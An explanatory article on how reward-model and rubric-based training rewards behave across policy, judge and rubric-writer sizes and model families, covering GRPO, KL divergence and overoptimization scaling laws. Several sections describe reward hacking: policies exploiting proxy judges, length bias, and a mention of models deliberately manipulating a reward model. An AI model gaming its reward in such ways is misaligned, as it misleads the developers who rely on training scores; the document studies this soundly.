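# How reward-model and rubric-based training signals hold up across model sizes and model families

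## Rubric rewards, reward models and what "scale" can mean

Developers first train a large language model on a very large collection of documents to predict what text comes next. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, in a phase known as post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model (called the policy) writes an answer, some procedure gives that answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

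In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the reward by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running the code against tests. Medical advice and explanations of scientific ideas cannot be checked this way, so developers commonly use a reward model or a rubric as a substitute for human judgement. A reward model learns from examples which answers people prefer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, and another language model checks the answer against it.

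### Reward models

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the policy against the reward model's scores. OpenAI used this procedure to build InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

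The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, and a reward model's score has meaning only in comparison with its other scores. The preference labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons.

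### Rubrics and judges

A reward model gives no reasons for its score. Rubrics address this by stating the criteria before scoring. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, in ordinary language, that an evaluator can check separately and reproducibly.

Rubric training can involve three models. The rubric writer produces the criteria (a human expert can do this instead). The judge, which some papers call a verifier or a grader, reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The policy writes the answers and is the only model that training changes. For instance, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and o3-mini and GPT-4o as the rubric writers.

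To turn the judge's verdicts into a reward, Gunjal and colleagues use a normalized weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Combining verdicts this way is called additive aggregation.

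Some rubrics contain negative weights for properties an answer should not have. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit when an answer avoids such a property, and divides the total by the sum of the absolute weights. An empty answer can therefore score above zero. If a rubric has positive weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 and one fault with weight −0.5, an empty answer meets none of the positive criteria but avoids the fault, so it gets 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2.

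### From rewards to updates

Most rubric studies train the policy with GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in their experiments), and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

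GRPO raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Older methods such as PPO train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. Comparing answers within a group also suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

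A medical question from Gunjal and colleagues can serve as a small worked example. A patient has severe metabolic acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The original rubric has seven criteria; three are enough here. The answer must recommend about 150 mEq (essential, weight 1.0), should explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (important, 0.7), and may interpret the patient's base deficit (optional, 0.3). Suppose the policy writes four answers:

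| Answer | Dose (1.0) | Partial correction (0.7) | Base deficit (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| B | met | not met | not met | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | not met | met | met | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | not met | not met | not met | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, their average is 0.125, and the square root of that is about 0.354. Answer A lies 0.5 above the mean, and 0.5 / 0.354 is 1.41. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squared deviations, which gives ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) names this choice, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things on which the estimate depends.)

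Answers B and C get the same weighted score, although B gives the right dose without an explanation and C explains the reasoning well but omits the dose. A doctor would hardly consider them equal. Because both scores equal the group's mean, neither answer moves the policy. Ties like this give the policy less to learn from.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would have produced the same advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A trivial difference between answers, or a small error by the judge, can therefore produce advantages as large as those from a large, real difference. If all four rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

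### How a proxy reward fails

Reward models and rubric judges both produce a proxy reward, the score used to train the policy as a stand-in for the quality people want. To check whether the proxy still tracks quality, researchers score the same answers with something they trust more. This second score is called the reference reward, and the policy never trains on it. Mahmoud and colleagues obtain theirs from three frontier models of different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and credit a criterion only when all three agree that the answer meets it. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. Because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, it can reveal that the judge is too lenient but not that the rubric is missing a criterion.

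The policy can raise a proxy reward only by changing its answers, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how much they have changed. For a trained policy P and its starting point Q, it is the sum over all possible answers y of

P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

A policy that can answer only yes or no might give each answer half the time before training and say yes 90% of the time afterward. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the original is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", but, as Lambert points out, it is not a true distance. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.51. Real policies have far too many possible answers to add up, so software estimates the sum from sampled ones. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence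 from the objective to limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. InstructGPT applied this penalty to the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects the main failure to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. At first the proxy and reference rewards rise together, but later the proxy keeps rising while the reference levels off or falls. Overoptimization is training past the point where the reference stops rising with the proxy. For example, if the proxy reward is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at three successive checkpoints and the reference reward is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45, overoptimization has set in by the third.

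Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the answers. It can start well before the reference declines, because each gain may be partly real and partly false. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and hacking occurs when training increases the bias. Under GRPO, a judge that gives every answer 0.1 too much does no harm, since the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the excess cancels. But if only long answers get the extra 0.1, the bias does harm because it gives them an advantage over shorter answers in the same group.

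### What "effective" and "stable" mean

A rubric reward is effective if training on it improves the policy on a measure it was not trained on. A rising training reward does not show this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that when the same raters supply both the training preferences and the final evaluation, a good result shows only that the policy has fitted those raters, who may have quirks. A better test changes the task or the evaluator. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores for open-ended science questions was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy rose by 0.053, to 0.388 ± 0.037. This is evidence of an effect outside the training task, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

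A training run is stable if it meets three conditions. First, the policy does not collapse into repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of odd characters, which Lambert lists among the signs of optimization gone wrong. Second, the gap between proxy and reference reward does not keep growing. Third, the result is similar when the run is repeated with another seed, which controls random choices such as which answers the policy samples. One good run may be luck, and a gain smaller than the usual difference between seeds is weak evidence that the reward helped.

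The second condition specifies a growing gap because a judge that is always a little generous raises the whole proxy curve by a constant, which is not evidence of hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks whether the two curves move apart during training. Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions from outside its training set, and two judges score the answers. One judge supplies the training reward, and the other is a stronger model from another family.

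### What can vary

"Scale" may refer to any of several parts of the training system. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a rubric system as a policy, a rubric generator, an evaluator that applies the criteria, a rule that combines the verdicts, and the general principles behind the criteria. Any of these can change while the others stay fixed.

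Policy size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model being trained; "7B" means seven billion. It affects which answers the judge scores. A larger policy may satisfy most of a rubric before training begins, and its wrong answers may be harder to catch.

Judge size affects how often the verdicts are right. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics help "across model scales", but they varied the size of the judge and always trained a 7B policy. With reward models, too, "scale" can refer to either the reward model or the policy. The InstructGPT team chose the two sizes separately, using only 6B reward models, partly because training at 175B could be unstable. Gao and colleagues varied the two separately. In one set of experiments they held the policy at 1.2B and changed the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and in another they held the reward model fixed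 and compared policies of 1.2B and 6B.

The size of the rubric writer affects which criteria the rubric contains. The writer and the judge often differ in size because of cost. The writer can finish before training starts, but the judge has to examine every answer the policy produces. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, as in the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues, checking each criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts each time a prompt comes up. A team on a budget therefore has good reason to pair a strong rubric writer with a cheap judge.

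A model family is a line of models with the same developer, pretraining data and architecture, such as Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Two 7B policies from different families were pretrained on different text, so they start with different skills and tendencies. Parameter counts are also not always comparable, because a dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a subset, chosen by a component called the router. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it can be classed as either a large or a small model.

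This makes it hard to generalize from the usual experiment. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen policy, as did Mahmoud and colleagues in their main runs. A reward that works there has been tested with only one range of answers, one set of starting habits and one balance of ability between policy and judge. All three may be different at 70B. The rubric may be too easy to separate good answers from better ones, or the judge may be weaker than the policy it grades. The reward may also work better, since a stronger policy can write more answers worth reinforcing. A model from another family has different starting habits even at the same size. Success on one 7B model is therefore weak evidence that the reward will work on a 70B model or on another developer's 7B model, and it has to be tested by training those models directly.

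## Learned reward models: what happens when the policy grows

Work on how overoptimization depends on model size goes back to 2022, when Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before its answers get worse. Later studies have reused their design, their curves or both.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires trusted scores for a very large number of answers, and human raters are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the score of InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized policies against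 a proxy's score, using the gold score as the reference reward. This design captures the errors a proxy makes in imitating its labels, but not the errors people make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

The team used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers without being updated, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. A larger n means stronger optimization. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The second method was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

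In one experiment, a 1.2B policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the answers. From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and regular patterns appear only in averages over many prompts.

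### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in reference reward follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods, but in both curves a describes how quickly the reference reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it as a prediction on data with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

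To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its slope to zero:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1, and d = exp(a/b − 1)

At this d, the gain peaks at b × exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak gain is about 1.36, at d = 2.72 (a KL divergence of about 7.4). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b) = 7.39 (a KL divergence of about 55), and beyond that point the policy is worse than before training.

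When the proxy gets larger, both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fits every proxy size and only b changes, becoming smaller as the proxy grows. The effect of a small change in b is considerable, as these made-up values show (a = 1 throughout):

| KL divergence | d | Gain with b = 0.5 | Gain with b = 0.4 |
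|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 | 1.70 |

Reducing b by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1. A larger reward model therefore raises the best result a policy can reach and lets training continue for longer before the result gets worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute a and b to different errors. If a proxy's score were the true reward plus random noise, optimization would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. The reference reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but under their assumptions about the noise it would never fall. They attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned from its examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after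 it has stopped helping. They expect this second kind of error to account for most of b, and take the decline in b as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

In their runs, a KL penalty did not raise the reference reward at any given KL divergence. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would have. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

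### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues also found that training the proxy on more preference comparisons raised the reference reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger proxies did not pass this threshold with much less data than small ones, though a footnote in the paper cautions that this last result contradicts some of the team's other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

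Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing pattern. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Up to constants, the gain grows as the square root of min(K, log M).

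The proof assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which gives a gain of σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of those 2M answers. The lower of the two limits applies. The paper also constructs a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same order, so the bound is fairly tight.

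In practice, the budget K should grow at the same rate as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The bound limits what the best possible policy could achieve, and it levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues start to fall. A policy that departs from the recommended budget can do much worse than the bound.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron line as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated all the answers. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so larger sets also had more prompts. The team then used each proxy to pick one of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In a second version, they gave more weight to answers with high proxy scores instead of picking one, which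 imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

With the 0.6B proxy and best-of-n sampling, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest reference reward reached at each amount of data M, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M did practically as well, at 99.0%. The tests favoured √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies when labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, the fits were looser (94.7% to 96.3%), and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments thus rule out fast growth in the highest reward with more data much more firmly than they identify the exact formula.

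The data limit grows slowly, so raising it takes many more comparisons. With σ = 1 and p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from √(2 × 11.0) = 4.69 to √(2 × 13.3) = 5.16, an increase of 10% for ten times the data. To reach the higher limit, the policy must also move further, which requires a KL budget of 13.3 instead of 11.0. If the budget stays at 8, the ceiling is 4 with either dataset.

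Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the proxy but not of the policy. They also did not train a policy, because both methods only select or reweight answers that the 4B model had already written. They suggest testing policy training and human preferences next.

### Larger policies against the same reward model

To isolate the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They repeated the comparison with a 3B proxy and saw similar results.

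The 6B policy started with a higher reference reward and gained less from optimization. The reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the 6B policy did not overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and reference reward was also almost the same.

This result was unexpected, because a more capable policy might find a reward model's weaknesses faster, making its reference reward peak earlier, as it does when the reward model is smaller. A check on whether the 6B policy simply moved further with each training step showed that it moved less.

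An equal gap is still less reassuring for the larger policy, because false reward makes up more of its apparent improvement when its real gain is smaller. In a made-up example, the gap at the peak is 0.4 for both policies, and the real gain is 1.0 for the small policy and 0.6 for the large one. False reward is 29% of the small policy's apparent improvement (0.4 of 1.4) and 40% of the large policy's (0.4 of 1.0).

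Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation, though only as a hypothesis, based on an earlier result that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference. In this view, the starting policy is the prior belief about what a good answer looks like, and the reward is evidence that shifts it. A larger model imitates human demonstrations more accurately, so it has a better prior. The evidence comes from the same reward model and shifts the larger and smaller policies by a similar amount.

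Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers acknowledge that a closer look could reveal trends they missed. They also expect their curves to fail if models become capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which the models they tested were not. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated rounds of reward-model training, still cites the result to help justify its choice of policy.

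Gao and colleagues saw a smaller gain at 6B, and *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in much larger models. Hou and colleagues trained GLM policies with 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters against fixed reward models and measured the improvement on three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science questions. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy. Part of the reason may be that a stronger model has already solved the easier problems and has less left to gain. Hou and colleagues also suspect errors in the reward model.

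The study has no gold model, so it cannot show where the reference reward peaks for any policy. It does give a reason for caution about training rewards, because in runs with the 9B policy the reward kept rising steadily, while benchmark scores made most of their gains early and then levelled off.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment methods leave out the separate reward model and train the policy on preference comparisons themselves. In the best-known one, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), the loss is the reward-model loss with one substitution. Where a reward model would supply a score, DPO uses

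implied reward = β × log( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

where P is the policy in training and Q its starting point. Training increases this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The constant β controls how freely the policy can move, and a small β allows a large KL divergence.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. The reference score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

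As KL divergence increased, results first improved and then got worse, as with separate reward models. When β was small, the 6.9B models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, although a quadratic in d had about the same error.

The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none when trained with IPO.

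This result need not conflict with the finding that the 1.2B and 6B policies overoptimized equally. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they compared those two policies. In direct alignment, a larger policy is also a larger implied reward model, and larger reward models are more robust in both studies. The direct alignment result therefore cannot be credited to policy size alone.

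Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of an answer alone predicts log(P/Q) on new prompts. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the policy had a smaller KL budget. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, falls back on simple features of the data, and that length is the simplest available. Adding a length penalty did not stop a 2.8B model from overoptimizing.

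A small reward model can also make answers longer during training. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models from 7B to 72B and used each in the same reinforcement learning recipe. With the 7B reward model, answers kept getting longer, and results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, depended heavily on whether the scoring corrected for style. With the 72B model, answer length stayed much more stable and the style-corrected results were the best.

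### Four policy sizes and one generative reward model

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a more detailed test of policy size. Qwen3 policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B were trained to write short stories, all with a 4B reward model. The paper's reward models are generative, meaning they read two stories and write out which is better instead of producing a number. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and DPO updates the policy. The gold model is a 32B Qwen3 model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of story pairs it had not seen.

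The team tried two kinds of reward model: an answer-only judge, which names the better story immediately, and a thinking judge, which writes out its reasoning first. On fixed pairs of human stories, thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges at every size.

Against the thinking judge, larger policies reached their best reference score much sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of the run, after about 460 steps. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, when it had seen roughly 25,000 prompts. The later part of the 4B run is a plain case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, and its rating by the gold model fell from 803 to 501. (These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and the two scales are separate. On either one, a lead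 of 300 points means winning about 85% of comparisons.)

When trained against the answer-only judge, the 8B policy kept improving until about step 450 and reached the highest rating of any run. The reward model had 4B parameters in both cases, so whether a large policy peaks early depends on how well the particular reward model stays reliable as the policy trains against it. Accuracy on a fixed test set predicts this poorly. In a separate experiment, a thinking judge taken from step 250 of its own training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which had 82.3% accuracy.

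The type of judge also affects whether extra parameters help more in the policy or in the judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B judge, but with thinking judges the reverse was true.

The comparison between the two judges has weaknesses. The judges differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. The gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share the preferences of the answer-only judges. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from 4B policies trained with each kind of judge, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, or about half. Stories can also get a high gold rating despite obvious faults. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line.

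The trend with policy size does not depend on comparing the two judges, but it comes from only one run per setting. The choice of random seed could move a peak by many steps, and nobody has repeated the runs to check. All the models also come from one family.

The early peak at 8B does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because they compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at equal numbers of training steps. If an 8B policy moves further from its starting point with each step of DPO, it could peak early, at step 130, yet at the same KL divergence as a smaller policy. In Gao and colleagues' study, the 6B policy moved less per step than the 1.2B policy, but that study used a different algorithm. The surviving KL measurements from the 2026 runs are not enough to tell whether this happened, because the records are incomplete and some values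 were smoothed before being saved.

The number of training steps also matters, because a stopping point that worked for a 4B policy would have been far too late for the 8B policy trained with the same thinking judge. Rubric rewards could behave differently, since a judge that checks separate criteria can be exploited in different ways than one that compares whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues have tested rubric rewards on 7B, 14B and 32B policies.

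## Judges and rubric writers of different sizes

Most published tests of "scale" in rubric training keep the policy at one size and change the size of the judge or the rubric writer. These tests help a team decide how much to spend on judging, but they show little about larger policies. The exception is when the policy acts as its own judge, because a larger judge then also means a larger policy.

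### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained their 7B Qwen policy on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

The team compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first, explicit aggregation, is the additive aggregation described earlier. In the second, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10, so the judge determines how much each criterion counts. For comparison, the team also trained other policies on ratings without a rubric, on ratings against a reference answer, or on a fixed list of four general criteria, such as conciseness, applied to every prompt.

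The team tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative improvement over ratings without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, but it was only slightly better than ratings against a reference answer. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, and the researchers attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires.

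GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also scored the HealthBench answers, where the larger of the two gains appeared. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is better evidence of real improvement because multiple-choice questions hardly need a judge. The error bars on that result come from ten evaluations of each trained policy, with the answer options in a different order each time, so they do not cover differences between training runs.

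### Larger and smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues first tested judges on a fixed set of about 3,000 medical answers that physicians had approved, each paired with a worse version written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Judges of several sizes rated both versions. Every judge gave the better answer the higher rating more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

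Accuracy on fixed answers is an unreliable guide to training, as Raychev and colleagues found with their story judges. Gunjal and colleagues therefore also trained a 7B policy under each of four judges, once with implicit rubric ratings and once with ratings that used no rubric. The policies' scores were as follows:

| Judge during training | With rubric | Without rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
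| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

The rubric helped under every judge, and the policy trained under the 7B judge gained most. The researchers also conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, since scores range from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

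That second conclusion depends on a single run. The scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without. Excluding the 7B judge shrinks the span without rubrics to 0.5 points but leaves the span with rubrics at 2.9, so among the three larger judges, scores were more consistent without rubrics.

The benefit does not decline steadily with judge size either. The 14B judge gained almost nothing from the rubric, and the policy trained under the 7B judge beat those trained under the 14B and 32B judges. Chance differences between runs could explain this pattern, but we can't check with only one score per setting. The rubric's benefit also varies between experiments. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, its relative advantage in this table is about 10%, compared with 31% in the main results.

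Gunjal and colleagues suggest that rubrics help small judges by breaking the task into yes-or-no checks. But this test used implicit aggregation, so the judges never gave a separate verdict on each criterion. A small judge might do better or worse if it decided each criterion separately, but the paper doesn't repeat the test with explicit aggregation.

The most important limit is that all eight policies started from the same 7B model. The phrase "across model scales" in Gunjal and colleagues' July 2025 abstract therefore refers to judges, and a later version says "across judge scales". The judges were the same size as the policy or larger, so the table doesn't show what happens when a judge is weaker than the policy it grades, as a 7B judge would be with a 70B policy.

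### A larger policy under three judges

In a later paper, *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, a 32B Qwen2.5 model, three times on the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge. Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics. The QUBRIC method rewrites vague questions into specific scenarios so that a model can write precise criteria for them.

The tests were ArenaHard, which has a separate creative-writing part, and PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the evaluation judge for every policy:

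| Judge during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three policies improved on the starting point and differed by less than 2 points on each test. The policy trained under Sonnet 4.6 did not visibly benefit from being scored by its own training judge. If anything, it did slightly worse, possibly because Sonnet rewarded longer answers during training and more of that policy's answers then hit the length limit.

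Zhang and colleagues think the smaller judge kept up because of how they write criteria. One of their examples requires an answer to explain "that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A judge only has to look for that statement. If the criterion asked for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge would have to know the science. They tested this idea by measuring how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the needed facts and 0.61 for criteria that did not. The second group had only 59 verdicts, against 5,327 in the first, but kappa was higher in the first group for all four judges.

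The similar results are more surprising because the judges mostly erred in opposite directions. When people reviewed 100 verdicts, they found that Qwen3-235B was wrong on 17 and too lenient in 16 of those, while Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 19 and too strict in 18. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them. GRPO may partly explain the similar results, since it cancels out any strictness or leniency that applies equally to a whole group of answers, but 100 verdicts are too few to tell how many of the errors were of that kind.

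The judges differ less in size than their parameter counts suggest. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 32 billion of the dense Qwen3-32B. All three judges were also at least as large as the policy. QUBRIC therefore supports using a 32B judge for a 32B policy when the criteria are explicit, but it does not show whether a much smaller judge would work. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy from another model family, but they compared judges only on the 32B policy.

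### Two judges of the same size

Size alone does not determine how well a judge uses a rubric. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the same rubrics to judges from several model families and measured how often each picked the best of two or more answers.

Xie and colleagues' method builds a rubric from pairs of answers with a known preference. A model writes criteria that should explain the preference, checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer, and revises them if the judge does not. Another step removes criteria that largely repeat others. After 70 pairs, new examples added almost nothing, and the method grouped the remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity. Every prompt gets the same rubric, whereas Gunjal and colleagues had a separate one for each question. Xie and colleagues made one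 version from human preferences and another from preferences based on GPT-4's scores.

These are the results for two judges with 8 billion parameters each, using the version based on human preferences:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, without → with rubric | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.9% → 93.5% (+0.6) | 76.2% → 79.8% (+3.6) |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.4% → 80.9% (+6.5) | 43.8% → 45.4% (+1.6) |
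| RM-Bench | 86.9% → 88.3% (+1.4) | 56.0% → 58.6% (+2.6) |
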